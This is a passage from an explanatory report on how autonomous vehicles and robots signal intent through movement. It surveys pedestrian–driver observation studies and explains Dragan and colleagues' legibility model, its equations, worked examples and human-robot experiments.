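# How autonomous vehicles and robots signal intent through movement, and how people read it

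## How road users and robots signal intent through movement

People who share a street or a corridor avoid collisions and settle who goes first mostly by watching one another move. A driver slows down or a walker drifts to one side, and the others adjust without anyone speaking or waving. Autonomous vehicles and mobile robots now share these spaces, and people watch them in much the same way. An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle that drives itself. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades automation from level 0 to level 5. Motamedi, Marcus and Pitts (2025), in *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation*, explain that a level 5 vehicle copes with all road conditions and needs no human supervisor. In this report, "driverless" refers only to a vehicle with nobody at the controls.

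An ordinary encounter between a pedestrian and a driver illustrates most of the important points about signalling intent through movement. A woman wants to cross a two-lane city street where there is no traffic light or zebra crossing. The road is seven metres wide, so she needs about five seconds to cross at a normal walking pace. A car 70 metres away is approaching at 50 km/h and will also take about five seconds to reach her. As she nears the kerb, she slows and turns her head towards the car. From this, the driver can tell that she is heading across the road rather than along the pavement, has probably seen the car, and has not yet committed to crossing. She judges from the car's distance and speed that she would have no margin, so she stops at the kerb.

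About 50 metres away, the driver begins to brake gently. At first the pedestrian cannot be sure of this, because a car that has just begun to slow looks almost the same as one that has not. Then the car's nose dips and it approaches her less quickly. She puts a foot in the road, and the driver sees it and keeps braking. Neither of them waves, nods or makes a sound. She clears the car's lane before the car has stopped, and the driver speeds up again behind her.

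### Signals and cues

The woman needed to know the driver's intent. An agent's intent is what it is about to do: where it is going, which manoeuvre it will make next, which side it will pass on, or whether it will yield, which means slowing or stopping so that someone else can go first. The braking kept the car from hitting her and also showed her what the driver intended. An action that has a practical effect and also conveys intent is an implicit signal. An explicit signal is an action or display whose only purpose is to inform, such as a hand wave, a horn or a lit sign. Flashing the headlights would have been an explicit signal, because it would not have changed how the car moved.

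Another distinction, easily confused with this one, concerns why the agent acted. A signal in the strict sense is something an agent does in order to inform, while a cue merely happens to inform, as dark clouds are a cue of rain. The driver's gentle braking may also have been a cue, if the driver always brakes like that for the passengers' comfort. But if the driver braked a little earlier than the stop required so that the woman would notice, the braking was a signal in the strict sense, although still an implicit one. Risto, Emmenegger and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Vehicle Interfaces*, observed drivers and pedestrians at urban intersections and made the same distinction. They hold that all movement communicates the driver's intention, but that some of it is gesture, which a driver makes specifically to communicate.

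The two cases look alike from the kerb, and the woman does the same thing in both, so "implicit signal" covers both from here on. The difference matters a great deal to whoever builds the vehicle. Any movement produces cues, whether or not the builder has thought about them. Human drivers also make gestures out of habit and courtesy, but a machine makes them only if somebody has built them into its planning.

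### How rarely people gesture

Observational studies have mostly found that drivers and pedestrians do not usually exchange a look or a wave. Dey and Terken, in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles* (2017), coded video of busy traffic in which pedestrians and drivers had to negotiate efficiently. They concluded that explicit communication was "rare to non-existent", that eye contact played no major role, and that pedestrians relied mainly on how the vehicles moved. According to the counts reported in *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter, 2021), 96% of the pedestrians at a crosswalk made no explicit gesture towards drivers, and no driver gestured to a pedestrian.

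Observers for a European research project, interACT, found much the same on a larger scale. In November and December 2017 they stood at six crossing places in Leeds, Athens and Munich, all on roads with a 50 km/h limit. Drivers had priority at five, and the sixth was a zebra crossing. One observer followed the pedestrian and another the driver. Of 989 cases, they kept the 701 in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the shared space at about the same time. In these they recorded two flashes of the headlights and no use of the horn. Drivers gestured in 19 (4%) of the 475 encounters that had data on their hands. About 6% of pedestrians gestured, averaged across the sites, while 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle.

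At the Leeds intersection, the observers recorded drivers slowing for the pedestrian in 59 of 200 encounters and stopping for them in only 13. Slowing was often enough, as it was for the woman at the kerb. The team also questioned 144 pedestrians straight after they had crossed. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver, and 27% of the whole group said they had used eye contact to show they meant to cross.

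These counts are limited because the team avoided rush hour and slow streets, and one would expect people on slow streets to have the time and proximity to gesture. The observers had also planned to record eye contact, but dropped the category after a pilot because they could not establish it with certainty. Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards the detection of driver–pedestrian eye contact* that earlier studies had assumed eye contact without objectively measuring it. The figures for waves, horns and headlights are therefore fairly reliable, but any claim about glances is much less so.

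### When movement is ambiguous

Some researchers give more weight to the driver's face and hands. Drawing on the literature, Motamedi and colleagues describe two steps. Pedestrians first judge by the vehicle's speed, its distance and the gaps between vehicles. Then, especially when these cues are unclear, they look for eye contact, a wave or another direct sign from the driver to confirm what they have inferred. The second step is impossible when there is no driver. Companies that build driverless vehicles take this concern seriously. Motional's *Building Pedestrian Trust in Driverless Vehicles* (2021) begins with a pedestrian who notices the empty driver's seat and who may be used to relying on gestures, eye contact and body language.

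For *Towards Transparency Between the Autonomous Vehicle and the Pedestrian*, Zileli, Boyd Davis and Wu watched 102 pedestrians in London in 2018, all trying to cross without a signal or control point. Half were at Piccadilly Circus and half on Exhibition Road, a "shared space" with deliberately vague boundaries between walkers and vehicles. By the researchers' count, 85% looked for signs of whether the driver intended to stop, and 42%, mostly at Piccadilly Circus, planned their crossing by watching what other pedestrians did.

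The 85% is weaker evidence than it first appears. A single researcher did the coding by eye in the street, and a person may look towards a driver either to see what the vehicle is doing or to let the driver know something. A pedestrian who checks whether a car is slowing is looking to the car for a sign of the driver's intention. The 85% in London and the 89% in the three-city count may well describe the same behaviour. A comparison at a crosswalk supports the view better. Significantly more drivers stopped for a pedestrian who looked them in the eyes than for one who looked above their heads. That result concerns how a pedestrian's gaze affects drivers, and it leaves open how much a pedestrian depends on the driver's gaze.

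The two-step picture is also compatible with the low counts, which is the main argument for it. If movement settles nearly every encounter, gestures will be rare and will cluster in the few encounters it doesn't settle. Counting gestures over hundreds of smooth crossings therefore doesn't measure how useful a wave is when a driver and a pedestrian have each stopped for the other. In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Barry Brown, who studies human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, says that human drivers clear up misunderstandings with a gesture, the horn or perhaps just a glance in a particular direction. On present evidence, it seems right that road users ordinarily coordinate through movement and use explicit signals when that fails.

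### Five elements of movement

Brown and two colleagues studied video of road users in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States, and picked out five basic elements of movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping.

A gap is the space a road user leaves or takes. A driver in a slow queue who holds back and keeps the mouth of a side street clear leaves a gap that a waiting driver can use. Haddington and Rauniomaa, in *Interaction Between Road Users* (2013), call this offering space. They studied it in recordings of British traffic and found that drivers may offer space by where they position themselves on the road.

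Drivers and pedestrians both signal intent by changing pace. In London, Zileli and colleagues saw drivers slow to let a pedestrian cross, and pedestrians who had started to cross step back to let a driver pass. For 72% of the people they watched, such a change of pace brought a response from the other road user.

A vehicle's position within its lane can also signal intent. Sripada and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers asked drivers to show pedestrians, by their driving alone, that they were not going to stop. Most drivers moved half a metre away from the pedestrian. A car that moves towards a pedestrian could be pulling in to stop or threatening to run them down, so Sripada and colleagues tested both meanings by showing 1,104 people animated clips of an AV. Moving towards the pedestrian to yield and away to drive on worked better than the reverse.

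Indicating announces a manoeuvre before it happens. The standard way to indicate is with the turn signal, which is an explicit signal rather than a movement, but drivers combine it with movement. Lee and colleagues (2023) found that most of the sequences drivers used to announce a lane change began with either the turn signal or a sideways movement of the car. The drivers in their data used the turn signal 79% of the time, compared with a reported 44% for drivers in the United States.

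Finally, the meaning of a stop depends heavily on where and when it happens. A car that stops well short of a waiting pedestrian appears to be yielding, while one that stops in the middle of an empty junction makes people wonder what is wrong. Risto and colleagues make the broader point that any movement pattern gets its meaning from the geometry of the road, the traffic at that moment and the local culture.

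Road users combine these elements into something like turns in a conversation. According to Brown, they can make and accept offers, make requests, show urgency and display preferences. A driver who slows early and leaves a gap in front of a pedestrian is offering to let her cross, and she accepts by stepping off the kerb. If she stays put, the driver may withdraw the offer by creeping forward. A driver who wants to change lanes makes a request by switching on the turn signal and edging towards the line. The driver behind in the next lane grants it by dropping back or refuses it by closing up. In each exchange, the second person has to read the first move correctly and quickly in order to respond to it.

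### Machines that signal without meaning to

Suppose a computer is driving the car from the kerb scene, and its planning software is designed to stop before reaching the woman and to lose as little time as possible. From 50 km/h, gentle braking of 2 metres per second squared must begin 48 metres before the stopping point, while firm braking of 5 metres per second squared can begin 19 metres before it. Both plans stop the car in the same place, but the late plan gets it there about two seconds sooner, so software that considers only collisions and travel time will brake late.

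For those two seconds, the woman sees a car coming at full speed, just as she would if it were not going to stop. She may well step back from the kerb, and then the car has braked hard for someone who has decided to let it pass. Nobody designed the late braking as a signal, but it is still a misleading cue. The late plan is safe and efficient, but it has poor legibility, which is the roboticists' term for how quickly and confidently an observer can infer the correct intent from part of a movement. They distinguish legibility from predictability, which is how closely a movement matches what the observer expects once she knows the intent.

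Indoor robots raise the same difficulty. *But where are you going* combines five studies of people who work alongside mobile robots in a large warehouse. The workers cared most about how the robots moved: whether they moved consistently, how much distance they kept, whether they gave people priority, and whether they showed that they had sensed someone.

A self-driving car can send the wrong signal even by standing still. In Brown's recordings, the cars' most common response to an unusual situation was to halt on the road, sometimes because of a slightly misplaced traffic cone. Brown says in Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) that drivers take even a slight slowing as a sign of what a car will do next, and base their own decisions on it. His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who rode self-driving shuttle buses for long periods and filmed what happened around them,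 says there that human interaction has no "time-out mode". The people near a stopped bus still have to work out what it is going to do. Some of them may already be making room for it to go, and in that case, she argues, it should accelerate quickly and take the opportunity.

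## How an observer infers a goal from part of a movement

People near a stopped bus, or at a kerb with a car approaching, have to infer early what the vehicle is about to do from what it is doing now. Roboticists have had a mathematical model of this inference since 2013. They developed it for robots reaching for objects on a table, so intent in the model means a goal, the place where the movement will end.

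### Two inferences in opposite directions

The model comes from *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013). Dragan and her colleagues argue that legibility and predictability depend on inferences that run in opposite directions. Legibility depends on how an observer infers a goal from a movement, and predictability on what movement she expects when she already knows the goal. They therefore reject roboticists' frequent assumption that a robot makes its intentions clear by moving as people expect.

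Suppose two bottles stand close together on a table and a robot reaches for the one on the right. If its hand goes straight there, it moves as anyone who knew the target would expect, but someone who didn't know the target could not tell which bottle it was reaching for until late in the movement. If the hand first swings out to the right, the target is obvious much sooner, but someone who already knew it would wonder why the robot was taking a detour. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. People write carefully when someone else has to read the note, but nobody expects such careful writing in a diary.

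In developmental psychology, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call the two inferences "action-to-goal" and "goal-to-action". Someone who sees a friend loading a coffee machine infers that she is making coffee, and someone who knows that she is making coffee expects her to fetch water. Neither inference follows from the evidence alone. A person pouring water from a bottle into a cup may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle or cool the cup down, and someone who wants to make coffee could in principle start by planting a coffee bush. Observers need some further assumption to narrow the possibilities.

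### The assumption of efficiency

Csibra and Gergely think that observers assume actions are efficient. Under their "principle of rational action", an observer takes an end state to be the goal of an action only if the action looks like the most justifiable way of reaching it in the circumstances. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes their best-known evidence, an experiment in which infants watched a small circle on a screen repeatedly jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took the new straight route, even though they had seen the jump before. Longer looking is the usual sign of surprise in such studies.

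Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, argue that one-year-olds can do this without attributing beliefs or desires to the circle, by relating the action, its end state and the obstacles directly to one another. That makes the principle useful for thinking about machines. Csibra and Gergely considered two other ways of inferring goals. An observer might recall what similar actions have led to before, but this fails when the action is new to her. She might also ask what goal she would have if she moved that way, but this fails when the agent's body is nothing like hers. Judging efficiency requires only some knowledge of what the agent can do and what obstacles it faces, and infants apply the principle to robots and geometric shapes as well as to people.

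Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) offer a more exact test for adults in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They treat the observer as running a planner backwards. Instead of working out actions from a goal, the observer infers which goal would have led a roughly efficient planner to produce the actions seen. A number in the model, β, sets how efficient the observer expects the agent to be. The higher β is, the more strictly the observer expects the agent to take the best available step.

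Sixteen people watched animations of a dot, described to them as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Across 99 animations, their ratings closely matched the model's predictions. The most informative animations included a wall that was either solid or had a gap. When the wall was solid, a dot that went around it could equally well have been heading for the goal in the upper or lower corner. When the wall had a gap, viewers who saw the dot go around it rated the lower goal much less likely, because a dot heading there would have gone through the gap. Viewers were evidently considering the route the dot had not taken. The best-fitting version of the model allowed the dot to change its goal along the way.

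### From efficiency to probability

Dragan and her colleagues turned this idea into an observer model, which is the machine's model of how a person watching it infers its intent from its motion. The model starts with a cost function, $C$, which assigns each path a number that is lower for paths the observer would consider more efficient. The simplest cost function is the length of the path. The most predictable path to a goal is then the one with the lowest cost.

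An observer will not be astonished by a path slightly longer than the shortest one, so the model gives every path some probability, which falls exponentially as the cost rises:

$$P(\xi \mid G) \propto e^{-C(\xi)}$$

Here $\xi$ is a complete path from the start $S$ to the goal $G$, $P(\xi \mid G)$ is the probability the observer assigns to that path when she knows the goal, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The quantity $e^{-C(\xi)}$ also serves as the predictability score, which lies between 0 and 1. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan explains why the curve is an exponential. If the observer expects paths of a certain average cost, the exponential is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions. The derivation also gives a factor that multiplies $C$ and sets how steeply the probability falls, which Dragan absorbs into $C$.

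Now suppose that the observer does not know the goal. She has seen only the part of the path from $S$ to the agent's present position $Q$, written $\xi_{S\to Q}$. To use Bayes' rule, she needs to know how probable this beginning would be if the goal were $G$. That is the share of the probability of all paths from $S$ to $G$ that belongs to paths beginning in this way:

$$P(\xi_{S\to Q}\mid G)=\frac{e^{-C(\xi_{S\to Q})}\int e^{-C(\xi_{Q\to G})}}{\int e^{-C(\xi_{S\to G})}}$$

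The integral on top adds up every way of continuing from $Q$ to $G$, and the one below adds up every way of getting from $S$ to $G$. A robot arm with many joints has far too many paths for this, so Dragan and her colleagues keep only the contribution of the cheapest path in each integral. Let $V_G(Q)$ be the cost of the cheapest path from $Q$ to $G$, and $V_G(S)$ the cost of the cheapest path from $S$ to $G$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each goal after the observer has seen part of the path:

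$$P(G\mid \xi_{S\to Q})=\frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{e^{-C(\xi_{S\to Q})-V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}\,P(G)$$

$P(G)$ is the prior, the probability the observer gave to $G$ before the movement began. $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities of all the candidate goals add up to one.

The formula simplifies because the cost of the movement so far, $C(\xi_{S\to Q})$, is the same whichever goal the agent has, so it cancels. Each goal is then weighted by $e^{V_G(S)-V_G(Q)}$ times its prior. The exponent is the agent's progress towards $G$, measured as how much lower the cost of reaching $G$ is from $Q$ than from $S$. With equal priors, the observer favours the goal towards which the agent has made the most progress. This observer would draw the same conclusion whether the agent went straight to $Q$ or wandered in a loop on the way, which is hard to believe of real people.

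The legibility score averages the posterior over the whole movement:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi)=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^*\mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\,dt}$$

$G^*$ is the agent's actual goal, $t$ is the time since the start, $T$ is the duration of the movement and $\xi(t)$ is the agent's position at time $t$. The function $f(t)$ gives more weight to early moments. A common choice is $f(t)=T-t$, which falls steadily to zero at the end. A path therefore scores well if the observer gives the actual goal a high probability from early on. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses this score, with the same weights and with path length as the cost.

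### Two goals, worked through

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) and heads for a goal at (1, 4), with another possible goal at (−1, 4). The cost is path length, the priors are equal and there is no scaling. Both goals are 4.12 from the start, so $V_G(S)$ also cancels, and the inference depends only on the remaining distance to each goal.

Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the agent is 2.06 from the right-hand goal and 2.50 from the left-hand one. The probability of the right-hand goal is

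$$\frac{e^{-2.06}}{e^{-2.06}+e^{-2.50}}=0.61$$

so the agent has covered half the distance and the observer is not far from tossing a coin. Now let the agent go first to (1.5, 2) and from there straight to the goal.

| | Straight path, at (0.5, 2) | Bent path, at (1.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to right-hand goal | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Distance to left-hand goal | 2.50 | 3.20 |
| Probability of right-hand goal | 0.61 | 0.76 |
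| Length of the whole path | 4.12 | 4.56 |
| Legibility score at constant speed | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The agent is no nearer to its own goal on the bent path than on the straight one, so the bent path's whole advantage comes from keeping the agent further from the other goal. But the bent path is about 11% longer, and an observer who knew the goal would consider it only 0.65 times as probable as the straight one.

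The absolute probabilities depend on the scale of the costs, so they don't show how confident a real person would be. Even when the agent is standing on the right-hand goal, this observer gives that goal a probability of only 0.88. Multiplying every cost by three changes the halfway figures to 0.79 and 0.97, though the order of the two paths stays the same. Predicting a real person's confidence requires fitting the scale to people's judgements, as Baker and colleagues did with β.

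Whether legibility and predictability conflict also depends on where the goals are. If the second goal lay directly behind the start, at (−1, −4), every step along the straight path would lead towards one goal and directly away from the other. The probability of the correct goal would be 0.98 at the halfway point. No detour could raise that probability, so the most predictable path would also be the most legible.

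In a crowded scene, the straight path can also be the clearest one available, even though it doesn't show the goal very clearly. If a third goal is added at (0, 4), between the original two, and the agent heads straight for it, that goal has a probability of 0.36 at the halfway point, (0, 2), barely above the one in three it started with. If the agent swerves to (0.5, 2) instead, the probability drops to 0.35 and the right-hand goal becomes the most likely at 0.40. Dragan and Srinivasa also found in their own examples that any exaggeration on the way to a middle goal suggests one of its neighbours.

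### The experiment with three characters

Dragan and her colleagues tested whether people judge predictability and legibility differently, as the model implies. They filmed or animated three characters reaching for one of two objects placed close together: a "point robot" (a dot moving on a screen), a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, and a human actor. Each character made a direct reach, which scored better on predictability, and a reach that bent away from the other object, which scored better on legibility. The researchers slowed the videos down, cropped out the actor's head so viewers could not follow the gaze, and kept HERB's timing, elbow and fingers the same in both reaches.

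The researchers recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and divided them between two tasks. In the predictability task, people knew the goal. They saw one character at rest, imagined and drew the path they expected, and then watched both reaches and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched. In the legibility task, each person watched a single reach and stopped the video when they had decided which object the character was reaching for. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored higher the earlier they came.

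The direct reach matched expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. The bent reach was more legible, with a mean score of 6.75 against 5.73; random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small, with the choice of path accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's responses in each task (η² = 0.02).

Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the small effects mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost function for each observer. That is probably part of the reason, but the paths also differed little on the model's own measure of legibility. HERB's two reaches scored 0.67 and 0.63, and a gap that small probably would not greatly change what people saw.

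The results also varied by character, which the averages don't show. The bent reach helped people infer the goal of the dot and of HERB, but it helped less with the human actor. People who watched the actor were usually right, but they waited longer before answering. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a slightly odd motion makes them less confident.

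The results for predictability were weaker. For the dot, the direct reach clearly matched people's expectations better than the bent one. The researchers also count the human actor as a success, but the paper and the thesis both print an adjusted p-value of 0.28, which is far from significant and may be a misprint for 0.028. The prediction failed for HERB, whose bent reach matched people's expectations at least as well as its direct one.

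A separate experiment also casts some doubt on the legibility result. Kebüde, Eteke and Sezgin showed 30 people a simulated robot reaching to grasp an object and asked them to guess the target during the movement. Several cues made the guesses faster and more accurate, but exaggerating the movement made them worse. Exaggeration stops helping beyond some point, which probably depends on the robot and the observer.

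### What people expected of HERB

The drawings show what went wrong. People mostly drew a straight line for the dot and the human actor, but for HERB, some drew a straight line and others drew a path much like the bent reach.

The researchers then asked five people without a technical background how they thought HERB would reach, and why, and got five different answers. One person thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock the other object over if it went straight. Another thought a robot would be more careful than a human. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. A fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, which would suit its hand better, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

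Each of these people reasonably expected an efficient reach, but they had different ideas of what efficiency meant for a body like HERB's. The HERB result is therefore compatible with the principle of rational action, but not with the assumption that path length is a good enough cost function for everyone.

Expectations can shift with very little experience. Dragan reports a further test in which 16 people first watched HERB make one direct reach towards an object in a different place. About 70% then chose the direct reach as the one they expected and the rest still chose the bent reach, though the group was small. In a separate study, Dragan and Srinivasa found that watching a robot made its motion significantly more predictable to people, but the benefit depended on how natural the motion was.

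### What the model takes for granted

In the formula for the posterior, the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". That is harmless in a maze with three letters or at a table with two bottles. Outside the laboratory, observers have to draw up the list themselves, and Csibra and Gergely stress that for humans almost anything can be a goal. When no goal fits, people may stop looking for one. According to the review *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, several studies suggest that infants of 7 to 12 months may not treat an inefficient action as directed at a goal.

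A pedestrian's list is usually short, since a car will either yield to her or not. But a self-driving car may halt because of a slightly misplaced traffic cone, as in the recordings mentioned earlier. If that possibility isn't on her list, the most efficient explanation of the stop is that the car is letting her cross. The formula also assumes that the goal stays fixed, but a driver may well decide to yield halfway through the approach. Baker and colleagues' better-fitting version, in which the goal can change, seems closer to a pedestrian's situation.

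The machine and the observer must also share a cost function, and the HERB result shows how easily they can fail to. They also need roughly the same knowledge of the scene. *Perceptual teleology* points out that a person who sees someone reach straight for an object despite an obstacle in the way may conclude that the other has not seen the obstacle. When a vehicle slows for something hidden from a pedestrian, the pedestrian is the one who lacks information. She will explain the slowing by what she can see, though it is efficient given what the vehicle has detected.

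Finally, the legibility score assumes that the observer watches from the beginning. The people on Mechanical Turk had no other task to distract them, but someone who looks up from a phone halfway through has missed the moments that $f(t)$ weights most heavily. In the worked example, this reverses the ranking of the paths. Suppose that she first notices the agent at the halfway point, with no opinion about its goal, and watches until it has covered half of the remaining distance. She gives the true goal a probability of 0.63 on the straight path but only 0.57 on the bent one, because there she sees the agent coming back from the right and heading partly towards the left-hand goal. An observer who had watched throughout would by then have reached 0.73 on the straight path and 0.81 on the bent one. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026)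 reports that distraction alters the effect of legible motion on people who meet a robot in a hallway.

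## How a machine plans movement that shows its goal

The legibility score measures how clearly a path would show the robot's goal to the observer in the model, but the robot still has to find a path that scores well. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) gives a method that starts from the most efficient path and bends it little by little in whatever direction raises the score.

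### Bending the path

The planner stores the path as a list of points, with the start and the goal fixed. The cost function in Dragan and Srinivasa's main example is no longer path length but half the squared speed, added up over the movement:

$$C(\xi)=\frac{1}{2}\int \lVert \xi'(t)\rVert^2\,dt$$

The cheapest path is still a straight line, and the calculations become easier. The planner then repeats three steps. At each point, it uses the posterior formula to compute the probability that the observer gives to the actual goal. It works out which small shift of the point would raise that probability fastest, and multiplies the shift by $f(t)$, the weight for early moments. Together these shifts make up the gradient of the legibility score, $\nabla L$. Finally, the planner moves the whole path a little way along the gradient:

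$$\xi_{i+1}=\xi_i+\frac{1}{\eta}M^{-1}\nabla L(\xi_i)$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the path after $i$ rounds, and a larger $\eta$ means smaller steps. The matrix $M^{-1}$ spreads each point's shift along the rest of the path, so the path curves smoothly.

With two goals, the gradient has a simple form. Let $G^*$ be the actual goal, $G'$ the other one, and $P$ the probability that the observer currently gives to $G^*$. If the cheapest cost from a point to a goal is half the squared distance between them, the shift at that point is proportional to

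$$f(t)\,P(1-P)\,(G^*-G')$$

The last factor is an arrow from the wrong goal to the correct one, and it is the same at every point on the path. If the robot is reaching for the right-hand of two bottles, every point between the start and the bottle moves to the right. The other two factors determine how far each point moves. $P(1-P)$ is largest when the observer is undecided, and $f(t)$ is largest at the beginning, so points early in the movement are pushed most strongly.

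The result is an exaggerated reach, although the program contains no instruction to exaggerate. Exaggeration is one of the Disney animators' twelve principles of animation, but Dragan stresses that in her work it "emerged out of the mathematics".

### Crowded and cluttered scenes

The amount of exaggeration depends on the scene. When the two goals are closer together, the efficient path is a weaker clue to the robot's goal, so the optimisation bends the path more. It also exaggerates more when the robot reaches for something nearby, because the robot could still switch to the other object with little extra movement.

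With more than two goals, each wrong goal pushes the path away from itself, weighted by how probable the observer thinks that goal is. If the correct goal is midway between two others, the pushes from left and right cancel and the path stays straight.

Observers expect a robot to keep its distance from an obstacle, so Dragan and Srinivasa added a penalty for closeness to the cost function. In their example, the optimisation still moved the path much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect, because passing there made it clearer which of the two goals the robot was heading for. A robot working near people would need a separate limit on how close it may come.

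The method is also not guaranteed to find the best path. It only improves the path it has, so different starting paths can lead to different results.

### Knowing when to stop

The two-goal example from the previous section shows what happens if the planner never stops. An agent starts at (0, 0) and heads for (1, 4), with another possible goal at (−1, 4). Under the new cost function, the probability of the right-hand goal depends only on the agent's sideways position $x$ and equals $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. Suppose the agent travels in two straight segments through a halfway point, taking half a unit of time for each.

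| Halfway point | Probability of the right-hand goal there | Cost of the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2), straight path | 0.73 | 8.5 |
| (1.5, 2) | 0.95 | 10.5 |
| (3, 2) | 0.998 | 21 |
| (6, 2) | 0.99999 | 69 |

The first metre of detour raises the probability a lot for a small increase in cost. Going from the third path to the fourth more than triples the cost and raises the probability by less than 0.003, but a planner that optimizes only legibility will still keep enlarging the detour. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that in two-goal cases like this one the gradient does not reach zero at any finite distance, so the legibility score keeps improving however strange the path becomes.

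Real observers would have given up long before. Unlike the observer in the model, they can conclude that the robot has broken down or is doing something else.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore put a ceiling, $\beta$, on the cost:

$$C(\xi)\le\beta$$

They call the paths under this ceiling the "trust region" because they trust the observer model there. Once the path reaches the ceiling, the planner removes the part of each step that would raise the cost further. In the example, a ceiling of 12 would stop the halfway point at about $x=1.8$.

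To find out how high the ceiling should be, the researchers made seven paths for a dot on a screen: a straight one and six with ceilings of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. Each person watched a slow, 28-second video of one path and stopped it once they had decided where the dot was going. In the 297 usable answers, the ceiling accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores, a much larger effect than the 2% in the experiment with three characters. Every path with a ceiling of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one, and the average score peaked at 40.

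Dragan and Srinivasa had expected scores to fall after the peak, but they didn't fall significantly. Most people who saw the most exaggerated paths stopped the video just after the dot set off to one side, while others waited until the end. That left the middle of the movement untested, so the researchers showed 90 more people only the first half and asked them to guess the goal and rate their confidence. Guesses were more accurate and confidence was higher at 40 than on the straight path or at 320. People who saw the path at 320 were also far more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

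The study therefore gives stronger evidence of where exaggeration stops helping than of where it starts to do harm. The number 40 applies only to that scene, since it depends on the distances and the cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa leave open how a robot should find the right ceiling in other scenes, but they suggest learning it from the user or setting it by how ambiguous the scene is. They think human movement would need a lower ceiling.

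### Working alongside the robot

Guessing where a dot is going is quite different from working with a robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person gathered the ingredients that went with that colour. The sooner people knew which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start gathering.

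Each person worked with three planners. One produced legible motion, one produced the most efficient, predictable motion, and one was a common "functional" planner, which searches at random until it finds a path without collisions. All movements took the same time. The third of four orders was the test, with the two possible cups close together and far from the robot.

The main measure was coordination time, the time from when the robot started moving until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster with legible motion. The two kinds of motion made no difference in the first order, where the cups stood well apart.

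Fifteen people finished the whole task sooner with legible motion, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and people took slightly longer to gather the ingredients. In the video recordings, some of them hesitated and looked back at the robot to check their guess. They had understood early but were not sure, and checking used up part of the time they had gained.

Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion. It also tended to get higher ratings than the predictable motion for fluency and trust, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Functional motion did much worse on almost every measure, but the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of a small set of functional paths. The comparison therefore shows more about how badly such a planner can mislead people than about how it usually performs.

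People also rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the efficient one. Some said the efficient reach went towards the other cup at first, though it did not. The 16 people mentioned earlier, who only watched and had no cup to guess, mostly expected the direct reach. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people rationalise, coming to see a movement as natural if it makes their own job easier. This helps designers, because a useful detour may not seem odd to someone working with the robot. But asking people whether a robot moved predictably is a poor way to find out what they had predicted.

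### Where the observer stands

So far the model assumes that the observer knows exactly where the robot's hand is in space, but what a person sees depends on where she sits. If she sits to one side of the robot and one bottle stands behind the other from her position, a swing to the robot's right moves its hand towards or away from her, and she will hardly notice it.

*Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) solves this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image the observer sees, and computing the cost there. Seen from the side, the farther bottle appears higher in the image, so the optimisation bends the reach upwards instead of to the right, at the same cost in real space.

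While something blocks the observer's view, the robot's movement can't change her guess about its goal, so the gradient is zero for that part of the path. The robot therefore moves nearly straight behind the obstruction and exaggerates its movement only where she can see it.

In an online test with a simulated robot arm and two viewpoints, people named the correct goal 44% of the time when the planner had allowed for their viewpoint and 20% when it had not. The difference is large, but if people were choosing between two bottles, as in the paper's other examples, guessing at random would have scored 50%. In that case, the ordinary legible motion misled people from these viewpoints, and the corrected motion was still poor. Nikolaidis and colleagues accept that changing the arm's path may not be enough for some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

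A moving robot can have the same problem when an observer isn't facing it. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation*, Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni designed paths for robot waiters so that the movements that reveal the robot's goal happen where a particular customer can see them.

### Curved or straight

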